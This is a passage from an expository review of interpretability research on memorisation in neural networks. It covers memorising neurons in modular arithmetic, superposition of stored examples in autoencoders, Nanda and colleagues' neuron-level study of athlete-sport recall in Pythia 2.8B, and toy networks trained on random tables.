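IPR = (|u₁|⁴ + … + |u_p|⁴) / (|u₁|² + … + |u_p|²)²

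With four components, the strengths (1, 0, 0, 0) give an IPR of 1, and four equal strengths give 1/4. A neuron's score is the average IPR of its two lists of input weights and its list of output weights.

Without weight decay, the network fitted nearly all its training examples, including the random ones, and was also close to 100% accurate on new sums. Its neurons fell into two groups, one with high IPR and one with low IPR. Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time, starting from either end of the scale:

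- When they started with the lowest IPR, accuracy on the random answers fell steadily. Accuracy on new sums and on the uncorrupted training examples stayed high.
- When they started with the highest IPR, accuracy on new sums and on the uncorrupted training examples fell. The network held on to the random answers for longer.

Memorising and generalising neurons can therefore be told apart and removed separately, at least in this network. The second experiment also suggests that the low-IPR neurons stored mainly the randomly labelled examples, while the network used the rule for the other sums. If these neurons had stored the whole training set, accuracy on the uncorrupted examples would have survived as well as accuracy on the randomly labelled ones, but it did not.

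The output scores support this. When the network received a sum whose training answer was random, its scores had two peaks, one at the memorised answer and one at the true sum. The network had computed the true sum and then overridden it. So for these examples, part of what the network computes on the way to a memorised answer is meaningful, but it represents the answer the rule would give.

Weight decay changed the relative sizes of the peaks. At a moderate setting, the network memorised only some of the random answers and gave the true sum for the rest. When Doshi and colleagues removed the high-IPR neurons from this network, it reproduced more of the random answers, so the weights had still stored some of those answers but the high-IPR neurons had overridden them. At a stronger setting, nearly all the low-IPR neurons disappeared. The network then scored 100% on new sums but only about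 65% on its training set, because it gave the true sums in place of the random answers.

Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output by an amount learned in training, had a similar effect on accuracy. It left the low-IPR neurons in place but reduced their outputs.

These experiments provide more information about memorising neurons than the progress measures do. A low IPR means that a neuron's weights are spread over many frequencies, as Nanda and colleagues had assumed of memorised solutions. Doshi and colleagues also found low-IPR neurons in a network trained without any wrong answers, and the neurons' IPR rose as the network generalised. But a low IPR only shows that a neuron isn't periodic. A neuron that responded to some other nameable property would also have a low IPR, because the measure detects only the kind of pattern that suits modular addition.

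In the network without weight decay, the low-IPR neurons helped to cancel the unwanted terms left over from the squaring, as well as memorising. This cancellation had little effect on which answer ranked highest, but it noticeably affected the loss. "Memorising neuron" is therefore a reasonable label for their main role, though removing them also removes some of the cancellation.

Sorting neurons like this requires knowing in advance what the rule looks like in the weights. Doshi and colleagues also trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits with some wrong labels, and weight decay again made the networks ignore those labels. But they had no equivalent of the IPR for these networks, and left sorting their neurons for future work.

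### Storing data points as features

The best positive description of a memorising state comes from a network that does no arithmetic. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a smaller hidden layer. Each input x had 10,000 features, and each feature had a 0.1% chance of being active, so about ten were active at a time. The researchers scaled every input to length 1. The hidden layer h had only two numbers:

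h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x′ is the reconstruction and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Each hidden state has only two numbers, so it is a point on a plane. The researchers could plot both the direction that W gives to each feature and the point where each complete training example landed.

In networks trained on small datasets, the features showed no clear pattern when plotted, but the training examples landed at the corners of a regular polygon, one at each corner. In networks trained on large datasets, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest. Most examples contained none of those five features and landed at the centre, or contained one and landed along its direction.

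It is possible to work out why a polygon makes a good memory. Two random inputs usually have no active features in common. Suppose the network has five such training examples, x₁ to x₅, and places them at the corners h₁ to h₅ of a pentagon by setting W = h₁x₁ᵀ + … + h₅x₅ᵀ. When example xᵢ comes in, the hidden state is hᵢ, and the output before the ReLU is

x₁(h₁·hᵢ) + … + x₅(h₅·hᵢ) + b

As in the layer that Garcia and colleagues designed, this is a mixture of everything stored, weighted by how well each item matches the current one. If the pentagon's squared radius is 1.447, the matching corner gets a weight of 1.447, its two neighbours get 0.447 and the two far corners get −1.171. If b then subtracts 0.447 times each feature's stored strength, the weights become 1, 0 and a negative number, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the output is exactly the input example.

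The same arrangement works for any number of examples that share no features, but the polygon's radius has to increase as examples are added. For T examples, the squared radius must be 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)), which is about 46 for thirty examples. In the trained networks, the hidden vectors did get longer as the dataset grew, up to about thirty examples. Henighan and colleagues note that a network with unlimited numerical precision could store any number of examples this way.

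Memorised examples suit superposition well. A network that has memorised many passages of text processes only one of them at a time, so the passages can share neurons without interfering. In a LessWrong thread on the paper, one of the researchers pointed out that a feature true of a single data point is as sparse as a feature can be. They also found it promising that a case of overfitting that looked so messy had turned out to be simple.

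### From single examples to shared features

As the dataset grew from small to large, the error on new inputs rose before it fell, a pattern known as double descent. The hidden layer was also hard to interpret in this range. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same stages, but his networks began to learn general features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Marius Hobbhahn, in *More findings on memorization and double descent*, replicated part of the work with fewer, less sparse features and found very similar shapes.

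The confusing middle stage later turned out to be partly a failure of training. In preliminary work reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained networks with a wider range of learning rates. Storing the training data gave the lowest training error up to about 500,000 examples, and storing general features did better beyond that. The earlier networks that had learned general features from 10,000 examples therefore fitted their training data less well than they could have by memorising it.

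What the memorising networks stored also changed as the number of examples grew. Up to about 1,000 examples, they stored each one separately. Above that, too many examples shared features for exact storage to work, so the networks stored clusters of examples with features in common. A cluster of two near-identical examples is still a microfeature, but a cluster of hundreds begins to look like a macrofeature. Memorising and generalising are separate solutions here, with a sharp crossover between them, but what the memorising solution stores gradually becomes more like properties that a person might name.

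A single network can also contain both kinds of feature. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The trained network had four general features and, in place of the fifth, a direction for the repeated example.

### Whether a stored data point is meaningful

The three questions about hidden states have favourable answers for a corner of the polygon. Anyone with the training set can decode the corner, because it identifies the example. The network must use it, because all information reaches the output through those two numbers. A single state can also be described briefly, as "example 7 of the training set".

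Describing the whole layer is harder, because it takes both a short instruction (space the examples evenly around a circle) and a list of which example sits at which position. If the examples have nothing in common, their order around the circle carries no information, and neighbours are no more alike than examples on opposite sides. The layer is then a readable lookup table, which contradicts the idea that a memorising layer must look like noise but fits the claim that such a layer represents only microfeatures.

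The autoencoder is also a weak test of the claim about intermediate concepts, because its correct output is its input and there are no concepts between the two for it to represent. In the athletes task, the equivalent of a corner would be "is Michael Jordan", which only identifies the person.

Failing to find structure in a hidden layer is weak evidence that none exists if the analyst does not have the training data. The two-number layer looked chaotic when the researchers plotted features but orderly when they plotted training examples. An analyst with only the weights and a list of general features would probably have concluded that the layer had no structure.

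### The rule in the background

The networks in these experiments all had something general to learn, which affects how much the experiments can show about lookup. A common explanation of grokking is that a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay favours the one that fits the data with smaller weights. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, while the weights needed for the rule stay about the same size, so beyond some amount of data weight decay should favour the generalising circuit.

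Nanda and colleagues' results with different primes are consistent with this. They trained each network on 30% of the possible pairs. Modulo 53, the answers to those pairs amount to about 4,800 bits. The network never generalised at the usual weight decay, but it did when weight decay was five times stronger. Modulo 113, the answers amount to about 26,000 bits, and the network memorised before it generalised. Modulo 401, they amount to more than 400,000 bits, and the network learned the rule immediately. Nanda and colleagues suggested the size of the memorised solution as a likely reason for these differences, but did not test it directly.

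According to Barez and colleagues, the competition account also correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on a much smaller dataset. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the account to a wider range of model and dataset sizes.

The role of regularisation in this competition varies between networks. The transformer in the addition experiment needed weight decay or another form of regularisation to generalise, but the network that Doshi and colleagues trained on corrupted sums could generalise without any. Jermyn found that general features appeared in the autoencoder when each feature had occurred about ten times in the training data, and that changing the weight decay did not affect this threshold.

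A network that memorises a table with a rule may therefore come to generalise with more data, longer training or a different setting. Its hidden layers can already contain the beginnings of the rule, as the pictures of the division network show, so an analyst who found something meaningful there could not attribute it to memorisation. Some of these networks did stay in a memorising state. Without weight decay, for instance, the addition network showed no sign of forming its circuit. But its training data still contained the regularities, which could have shaped what its neurons learned.

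The random answers in the corrupted sums come closest to pure memorisation, since nothing else in the training set helps to predict them, but the network stored them as exceptions to a rule it was also computing. Researchers have to train a network on a table with no rule to see what its hidden layers hold when it can do no better than memorise.

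## Taking apart factual recall in a language model

A list of people and their occupations is close to a table with no underlying rule, and language models learn many such facts while training to predict text. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out, down to individual neurons, how one model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They explain in the opening post of their series that they wanted to see how a model packs many facts into shared neurons. They deliberately chose a kind of fact where they did not expect intermediate representations to matter.

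The researchers studied Pythia 2.8B, a transformer with 32 layers (numbered from 0), because it was the smallest model that could name the right sport well for many athletes. Each prompt gave one example, that Tiger Woods plays golf, and then a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The example used golf to avoid favouring baseball, basketball or American football, the three sports under study. The researchers started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata and kept about 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

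This filter probably let in some lucky guesses. If the model guessed at random for 1,000 athletes it had never learned about, it would get about 333 right. The researchers set the threshold at 50% to keep lucky guesses rare.

### Cutting the model down to five layers

The Google DeepMind team worked backwards from the answer. They replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer with its output for an athlete in another sport, and let the change affect the final scores directly but not through later layers. Only a few of these replacements changed the scores much. The important attention heads mostly drew their information from the last token of the athlete's name, so the sport must already have been represented there.

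The most important head was head 20 of layer 16. An attention head passes information on through a fixed matrix, and the model's output weights turn the result into a score for each possible next token. Multiplying these matrices gives one direction in the residual stream for each sport. The researchers used the three directions as a linear probe. They preferred this to training a probe because weights taken from the model were less likely to overfit and showed which directions the head uses. When they replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with this probe, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

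The same probe, applied to earlier layers, was right for about 90% of athletes after layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. The researchers believed later MLP layers mostly strengthened an answer the earlier ones had already produced. They ended their circuit at layer 6, but accuracy rose fairly continuously, so they could have chosen almost any layer from 4 to 15.

The researchers then removed the parts of the prompt and model that the lookup did not need. Deleting the text before the athlete's name made little difference, so the model looks up the sport whether or not the prompt has mentioned sport. Ablating the attention heads from layer 2 onwards also made little difference, but ablating attention in layer 0 or layer 1 severely impaired the lookup. The early attention layers therefore combine the parts of the name, and the MLP layers do the lookup. After these removals, the probe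 was right for 85% of athletes at layer 6, and for up to 94% when the researchers included more layers.

For athletes whose names consist of two tokens, they could also replace the early attention layers with a simple sum. The result, which they called the effective model, is short enough to write down if we leave out constant offsets and a rescaling step before each layer:

h₂ = first(Michael) + last(Jordan)

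hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + MLPₗ(hₗ), for l = 2, 3, 4, 5, 6

sport = the highest of the three probe scores on h₇

Here "first" and "last" are tables with one vector for each token. They use different parts of the residual stream, so "Duncan" as a first name has a different vector from "Duncan" as a surname. The effective model gives the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. The five MLP layers contain about 50,000 neurons. Everything else in the circuit is simple and linear, so any explanation of how the model gets from a name to a sport has to come from these layers.

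### Why a linear map cannot do the lookup

The layers have to do more than add up clues from each name. Suppose a linear score for basketball gives 2 points for Michael, 1 for Tim, 3 for Jordan and 2 for Duncan. The four possible names then score:

| | Jordan | Duncan |
|---|---|---|
| Michael | 5 | 4 |
| Tim | 4 | 3 |

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, the two real basketball players, have a combined score of 8. So do Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The totals match for any choice of points, because both pairs contain the same four names:

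f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

A linear map cannot recognise Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also recognising Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. If both players score above some threshold, the two mixed names can't both score below it.

A single neuron has the same problem, since its non-linear function acts on a linear score. If it responds to both players, it must respond to at least one of the swapped names. Two neurons can solve this if each responds to one player, but using a separate neuron for every athlete would be very inefficient. The researchers wanted to know how the model uses the same neurons for many athletes and still distinguishes between those athletes.

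### Two hypotheses about the lookup

The Google DeepMind team tested two hypotheses. They called the simpler one single-step detokenization, where detokenization means combining tokens into the thing they name. On this hypothesis, each neuron recognises a set of athletes and each athlete activates many neurons. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan might respond to any name that combines Michael or Tim with Jordan or Duncan. It would respond to Tim Jordan by mistake, but other neurons would group the athletes differently, so the neurons' outputs would reinforce one another only on the right answer.

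These neurons would all read the name directly and write out every fact about the person. One MLP layer could do this, with no intermediate state between the name and the facts.

Under the other hypothesis, hash-and-lookup, the early layers hash each full name into a vector nearly at right angles to the vectors for all other names, and the later layers match these vectors to facts. A baseball neuron, for instance, could have input weights equal to the sum of the hashed vectors of all baseball players. Its score would be high for any of these players, but close to zero for a name that combines one player's first name with another's surname, because that name would hash to an unrelated vector.

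Hashing does not require knowing who the people are. A network with random weights should be fairly good at it, because hashing only has to obscure the existing similarities between names. The facts would be stored in the lookup layers.

The two hypotheses have different consequences:

| | Single-step detokenization | Hash-and-lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Do later MLP layers depend on earlier ones? | No | Yes |
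| Do the same neurons matter for every fact about a person? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Where does the model combine first name and surname? | In the neurons that write the sport | In earlier layers |
| Do the early layers treat famous and unknown names alike? | No | Yes |

The researchers stated both hypotheses in a strong form so that experiments could refute them. They did not expect either to be exactly right.

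### Evidence against a single step

The researchers tested whether the MLP layers depend on one another by cutting the connections between pairs of them. They replaced what one layer passed to another with its average over many athletes, but left the first layer's connection to the attention heads intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from layer 2, so the later layers rely on something that the earlier layers compute.

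This does not quite prove that what layer 2 produces is an intermediate step. For example, if layer 2 always doubled the surname's vector, later layers could have adapted to the doubled vector and still read the name directly. Cutting the connection would then do damage even though layer 2 had computed nothing about the athlete.

The researchers next looked for neurons that several facts share. They found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall. They then replaced each neuron in layers 2 to 6, one at a time, with its average value and recorded how the log probability of each right answer changed. Under single-step detokenization, a neuron that matters for one fact would also matter for the other eight. The correlations between facts were very low, except for a moderate one between the year Jordan entered the NBA draft (1984) and a year he played in the Olympics (1992),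 perhaps because both answers are years.

These low correlations could be misleading if other neurons compensate for the missing one, and nine facts about one man are a small sample. The correlations are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model first forms a single state meaning "is Michael Jordan" and then reads all nine facts from it, because removing a neuron that helps to form that state might be expected to harm all nine. They do not rule the idea out, however, because removing the neuron might instead shift the state slightly in a direction that helps some facts and harms others.

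The third test measured where the model combines the first name with the surname. Researchers can quantify how far a neuron responds to the combination, beyond what each part contributes, with a measure called non-linear excess:

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name + Jordan) − E(Michael + other surname) + E(other first name + other surname)

Each E is an average activation. The team used about 100 first names and 100 surnames, so the last average covered about 10,000 combinations. The excess is zero if the effects of the two names add up. It is positive for a neuron that needs both names and negative for one where either name is enough.

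The neuron ReLU(x + y − 1), which recognises Michael Jordan, shows how the measure works. Before the ReLU, its values for the four kinds of name are 1, 0, 0 and −1, so the excess is 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0. After the ReLU, they are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the excess is 1. The ReLU produces all of the excess, so this neuron combines the names itself. If a neuron already has a positive excess before its non-linear function, an earlier layer has combined the names.

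Pythia's neurons use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. For each neuron, the researchers measured the increase in excess across the GELU and weighted it by the neuron's direct effect on head 20 of layer 16. They then summed the results and divided by the total excess in the sport score. If detokenization happened in a single step, this ratio would be near 100%, but the median was about 23%. Many of the neurons that write the sport were therefore using a combination that earlier layers had made.

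The researchers were wary of relying too heavily on this result because it is a difference of differences of differences and they made many subjective choices in calculating it. They reported that other choices gave similar results. Together with the other two tests, the result is strong evidence that the lookup has intermediate states.

### Evidence about hashing

If the early layers only hash, a probe should fail to find the sport in them and then suddenly succeed in the lookup layers. The researchers trained linear probes after each layer on 80% of the names and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for ten random splits.

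Before any of the five MLP layers had acted, probes on the summed name vectors were already right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Some names contain a token that nearly identifies the athlete, so that token's embedding can include the sport. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. The jump suggests that the layers partly specialise, but the smooth rise before it rules out a clean split between hashing and lookup.

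The early layers also respond differently to known and unknown names. The researchers paired up first names and surnames from their dataset, then compared the length of each MLP layer's output vector for real athletes and invented names. Real athletes' names produced longer vectors, even in layer 1. That layer contributes little to choosing the sport, but it seems to help later heads detect whether the name belongs to an athlete.

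Another experiment gave hashing some support. The researchers took two real athletes, A and B, and swapped their surnames to make two unknown names, C and D. For a linear layer M, the equation for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan implies that M(A) + M(B) equals M(C) + M(D). They measured the distance between the two sums and divided it by the distance they got with two arbitrary unknown names, C′ and D′:

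ratio = ‖M(A) + M(B) − M(C) − M(D)‖ / ‖M(A) + M(B) − M(C′) − M(D′)‖

The ratio is 0 if the layer preserves the additive structure of names and close to 1 if it destroys that structure. In the second case, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan are no more related to the two players than any other names are. Most layers had ratios between 0.6 and 0.7.

Any non-linear layer breaks this structure to some extent, so the researchers shuffled the model's MLP weights and repeated the measurement. The shuffled layers scored only 20% to 40%, so training had made the layers break the structure more than the non-linearity alone would. The effect on the residual stream was smaller, because each layer's output is added to what was already there. The effect grew from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6. The results were similar when the researchers started from two unknown names instead of two athletes,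 as one would expect of hashing.

Breaking up names may still be only one of several things these layers do. The researchers concluded that pure hash-and-lookup is false, but that the early layers may mostly hash while also adding some information about the sport. They had doubted the pure version from the start because, even if the early layers only hashed at some point in training, further training would adapt them to the names that matter.

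The partial version fits all these results, but it would fit almost any others too. The team found it extremely hard to think of an experiment that could refute it.

### A baseball neuron

Most of the lookup was spread over many neurons, but one neuron in layer 5 responded more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes. Its AUC was 89.3%, which is the probability that a randomly chosen baseball player gets a higher value than a randomly chosen other athlete. Chance is 50%.

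The model also uses this neuron. Replacing its output with the average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, equivalent to a drop in the probability of the right answer from about 85% to 75%. Setting the output to zero raised the loss to 0.559, equivalent to a probability of about 57%.

Such a neuron could look up athletes by responding to something particular to each one, or it could amplify a "plays baseball" signal from earlier layers. Its input weights pointed partly in the direction that encodes baseball, which indicates amplification. To see what else it did, the researchers removed three directions from its input weights: the direction the neuron writes to, the direction for baseball, and the direction for baseball relative to the other sports. The neuron's AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83%, so it must also use other information, though this could include an earlier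 signal for baseball that points in a different direction.

One experiment at first seemed to show that the baseball neuron was looking up individual athletes. For each athlete, the researchers took the hidden state and removed its component in the space spanned by all the other athletes' hidden states, which should have left only what was unique to that athlete. The neuron still had an AUC of about 60% on these remainders.

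The team later realised that the experiment could not show this. Suppose every baseball player's hidden state consists of the same "plays baseball" direction plus a lot of random noise. The other athletes' states then contain only noisy copies of that direction, so the space they span may not fully include it. The hidden states had 2,560 dimensions, and removing the space spanned by about 1,500 other athletes left about 40% of them. Some of the shared signal could have survived there, and the neuron could have scored above chance by detecting it.

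In news articles, the neuron was active in contexts related to baseball and sometimes other sports, such as cricket. In Wikipedia articles, it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links" and to the "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader of the Google DeepMind post on LessWrong suggested that the neuron may respond to "goal" because it partly signals "not American football". The neuron lowers the score for American football as well as raising it for baseball, and American football has no goalkeepers.

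### Decodable, used and mostly indescribable

The sport can be decoded from the hidden states at every stage, with increasing accuracy, and head 20 of layer 16 uses what the layers write. But the decoded information is only a partial answer, as is the baseball neuron's "probably plays baseball" signal.

The hidden states also carry the parts of the name, such as "first name is George", but these only restate the question.

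The researchers could describe the states that would explain how the model gets from the full name to the sport only by listing athletes. Cutting the connections between layers showed that something important passes along them, and the measurements of non-linear excess suggest that it includes some combination of the first name and surname. The network therefore has intermediate states in the ordinary sense, and it uses them. Even if pure hash-and-lookup had been right, the hashed vector would have meant only "is Michael Jordan", which is a microfeature.

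This outcome is consistent with the argument that pure lookup has no intermediate concepts to find, but it is weaker evidence than a successful explanation would be. The researchers tested two of a very large number of hypotheses, and Nanda described the choice as fairly idiosyncratic to his own intuitions. After six or seven months of full-time work in total, they had come to suspect that the mechanism might be fundamentally uninterpretable, but were nowhere near ruling out an explanation.

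### Few facts, many neurons

The study used 1,500 facts to investigate 50,000 neurons. Recording which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays takes at most about 2,400 bits, while the five layers have roughly 250 million weights. The researchers expected the model to store more than 50,000 facts of all kinds, so most of what these neurons do would be unrelated to the athletes in the dataset. The 1,500 facts could therefore be too few to show a pattern that is obvious across all the facts the model stores.

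Nanda and colleagues had some evidence that more data would not have been enough. They trained small networks on pairs of integers, where they knew every fact and could generate as many as they liked, but found these networks no easier to interpret. LawrenceC pointed out in a comment that the post meant to cover this work did not mention any trained networks. The researchers told him privately that they had run several such experiments but left them out because the results were all negative. Without the details, it is hard to judge how thorough those experiments were.

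The task is not pure memorisation either, because clues such as a name's cultural origin can hint at the sport. These clues would make the sport easier to read in the early layers, so some of the smooth rise in probe accuracy may come from rules of thumb rather than lookup.

The facts were also all of one type, and the most detailed tests used only athletes with two-token names. The researchers thought recall of other attributes of people and things would probably work the same way. They were less sure about facts organised in a hierarchy or questions that require several steps of reasoning.

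### Multi-token embeddings

Nanda and colleagues could not explain how the early layers perform the lookup, but they proposed that it produces a "multi-token embedding", a vector for a whole name with separate directions for attributes such as the sport. The model would need this because ordinary embeddings cover single tokens, while many people and things have names several tokens long. The early layers also have to identify which tokens form the name, since it might have two tokens, as in "Michael Jordan", or three, as in "Queen Elizabeth II".

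Sometimes two famous people share a name. The researchers guessed that the model either ignores the less famous one or looks up a blend of both, which later layers resolve using the context.

Nanda and colleagues recommended treating the early MLP layers like an ordinary embedding table, whose vectors can have meaningful directions even though nobody expects to find a meaningful algorithm inside it. Analysts could treat these layers as a black box that produces multi-token embeddings, and study what the embeddings represent and how later layers use them. The researchers expected most of the computation that matters for understanding a model's behaviour to happen in the middle and late layers anyway.

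A risk of this advice is that someone who doesn't understand the box cannot be sure of having found every fact that comes out of it. The researchers' answer was to check how much of the model's performance on a representative sample of text the known facts can account for. That would show how much is missing, but not what is missing.

The researchers doubted that sparse autoencoders would explain how the MLP layer computes its features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons, and a very large autoencoder might well find one for "is Michael Jordan". But if each feature is spread over many neurons, an analyst would still need to know what all those neurons do to understand how the layer computes it.

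Treating the early layers as a black box is safer if they do little else. The Google DeepMind team tested this by taking text from the Pile, a large collection of documents, and cutting it down to its last few tokens. They compared the residual stream at the final token with and without the earlier text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If early layers only assemble names and words from nearby tokens, removing the earlier text should not change their output.

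Shortening the text made a small difference even at layer 0, where similarity was typically above 0.9 but often below 0.95. A similarity of 0.9 means that the shortened text accounts for about 81% of the vector's squared length. The similarity fell gradually until about layer 10. Punctuation and common words such as "and" depended more on distant text than other words did, perhaps because the model can start using them without first combining them with their neighbours.

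The early layers therefore specialise only partly in nearby text. One reader drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same graph, arguing that these layers must bring in much of the more distant information because, even with ten tokens of context, a gap remained and grew fastest there. The researchers replied that they counted ten tokens as short-range and had meant that early layers attend less to text about 100 tokens back.

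### Tests on other models

Pythia 2.8B is small and old by current standards, and later work has checked parts of this account on other models. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), a study of how to remove facts from models, repeated the sport probes on three larger ones, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. As in Pythia, the probes improved greatly over the early layers, from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8. But attention heads after layer 2 also affected how the models represented the sport, so the clean separation between gathering the name and looking it up may be partly peculiar to Pythia. Those heads could also do other jobs, such as joining tokens together.

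*Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that early MLP and attention layers at the tokens of a name were important for factual recall in every language model it tested. The same early layers were important when Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B received a picture of something instead of its name. They were not important for pictures in three LLaVA-type models, although the language models inside those three used them for names in text. Early lookup therefore seems to be common, but it seems to depend on the input arriving in a form the early layers can use.

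Other researchers have also found no layer at which the lookup is finished. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) compared the final vector for a name with the outputs of earlier layers and described the process as smooth, iterative and "massively superposed". This fits the gradual improvement of the sport probes.

The best evidence on how models combine tokens comes from ordinary words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied words split into several tokens in twelve models from eight families. In every model, attention carried a signal from the earlier pieces of the word to the last piece, and an MLP layer then combined the two. The athlete circuit follows the same order. But the method requires comparing a split word with the model's vector for the same word as a single token. Most proper names have no single-token version, so the paper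 does not show whether models combine the pieces of names in the same way.

In the closest follow-up, published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Batson, Chen and Jones used a sparse autoencoder to study an 18-layer model on the original prompts. They looked for the features at the token "Jordan" that did most to favour "basketball" over "golf". The top feature also responded to words such as "layup" and "point guard", so it represented basketball in general.

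More surprisingly, some other features responded to the ends of names, such as "Judas Priest" or "John Cena", and contributed to the answers for Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth but not for Serena Williams. The researchers guessed that the model linked tennis to "Serena" alone but needed the full name for the other two. They tested this on a handful of athletes by changing each surname to Smith. The model's answer stayed the same in exactly the cases where the "Judas Priest" feature had contributed little, and got worse where it had contributed a lot.

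Many names share the property "this token ends a name", which a person can describe briefly. It comes closer than anything else in the Pythia study to a readable intermediate state, because it is neither the sport nor one of the names. But it does not indicate which sport to choose, and the researchers estimated its contribution from gradients instead of removing it. They also took their features from layer 9, where the basketball feature was already present, so they did not observe the lookup in progress. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

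These follow-ups mostly support the outline of the circuit, in which early layers turn a name into a vector of attributes and later heads read the attributes out. The review *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also cites the Pythia study as confirmation that models add information about a subject mainly in their MLP layers. The neuron-level tests of hashing and detokenization have received much less scrutiny.

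Models built for the purpose give some support to the black-box approach, because their lookup can be replaced with little effect on the rest of the model's predictions. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) swapped a transformer's fact-storing layer for one that matched books to different authors, and the loss on the words that weren't facts worsened by only about 3%.

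### The replies and Nanda's later view

The commenter WCargo asked whether layers 2 to 6 might all do the same computation, with features overlapping differently in each, so that the model's confidence grows with every layer. Nanda replied that the layers do not seem to work in parallel, because cutting the connections between them breaks the lookup.

Roger Dearnaley proposed finding where a fact is stored by changing it. One could retrain layers 2 to 6 so that the model gives a single athlete a different sport, while penalising every other change to the weights, and then see which neurons had changed. Repeating this for many athletes might show whether the model uses hashing, a single step or a mixture of methods.

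Nanda objected that training can change a model's answer by adding a new fact elsewhere that drowns out the original, leaving the original intact. The experimenter can't easily distinguish this from a change to the original fact. He cited ROME, a well-known method for editing facts, as an example. Chughtai and colleagues also note evidence that ROME may just insert a "loud" fact, and that the layer where an edit works best does not reliably show where the model stores the fact. Dearnaley's penalty would discourage large changes, but a small addition in the wrong place could still satisfy it.

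Nanda reviewed the project about a year after publication, for LessWrong's annual review of older posts. He still thought the circuit analysis was good and counted it among the studies of factual recall he trusted most, though he admitted he was biased. But he considered the results "fairly negative" and thought the project had taken much longer than it should have. He had seen only a few scattered examples of work that built on it. The auto_circuit software library reuses the project in a small way, with a ready-made version of the athlete circuit documented in *sports players official*.

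His main conclusion was that reverse-engineering this kind of computation neuron by neuron is "cursed". He recommended other approaches, such as transcoders. A transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a larger substitute trained to give the same outputs while using only a few of its units at a time. It might be easier to interpret than the original layer, but if the facts are arbitrary, its units could still stand for individual athletes.

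## Small networks trained on arbitrary tables, and weights written by hand

Training a small network from scratch on a random table avoids two weaknesses of the athlete study, because the researchers know every fact in the table and no rule can help the network.

In unpublished experiments, the Google DeepMind team trained networks with one or two MLP layers to map pairs of integers to random binary labels. The two integers are like a first name and a surname, since neither alone determines the answer. The team found neither meaningful intermediate states nor sparsity, where only a few neurons matter for each fact.

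This result deserves little weight, because nobody else can check what the team tried, how large the networks were or how close they were to capacity. Spare capacity could matter a lot, because a network that has it can devote more neurons to each fact and might look quite different inside. We can conclude at most that capable researchers who knew all the data did not find structure easily.

### One layer and a table of random bits

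BorisTheBrave (2025), in *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, described a similar experiment in more detail. The network receives two tokens, p and q, each with m possible values, and has to output the bit in row p and column q of a random table. It adds the vectors for the two tokens and passes the sum through one MLP layer. In the simplest version, every token has a direction of its own, and the output of neuron i is

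hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ(p) + W′ᵢ(q) + cᵢ)

Each neuron has one weight for every possible first token, one for every possible second token and an offset. Its outputs for all the pairs form a grid of the same size as the table, and the network has to add up these grids, with suitable weights, to reproduce the table. BorisTheBrave gives an example with two hand-made neurons. One outputs 1 when both tokens are 0 or 2. The other outputs 1 when p is 0 or 1 and q is 1. Their outputs add up to the target bits as follows:

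| | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| p = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| p = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

Each of these neurons has a description shorter than its list of outputs. In a table with 100 rows and 100 columns, a neuron has 10,000 outputs but only about 200 weights, and "p is in this set and q is in that set" is enough to describe a neuron like the ones above. But every neuron in this kind of layer has a description shorter than its list of outputs, even before training, because the layer adds the contributions of the two tokens before the ReLU. The members of each set also have nothing connecting them except that grouping them helped to fit the table, so a short description does not guarantee a property that anyone would recognise.

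The trained networks were messier than the example. Their weights took many different values, they subtracted neurons' outputs as well as adding them, and the solution was spread fairly evenly across all the neurons. In the best configurations, a network needed only about half as many parameters as the table had entries to learn the whole table, so each parameter stored about two bits. At that rate, about 25 neurons can store a 100 by 100 table, which is about 400 facts per neuron.

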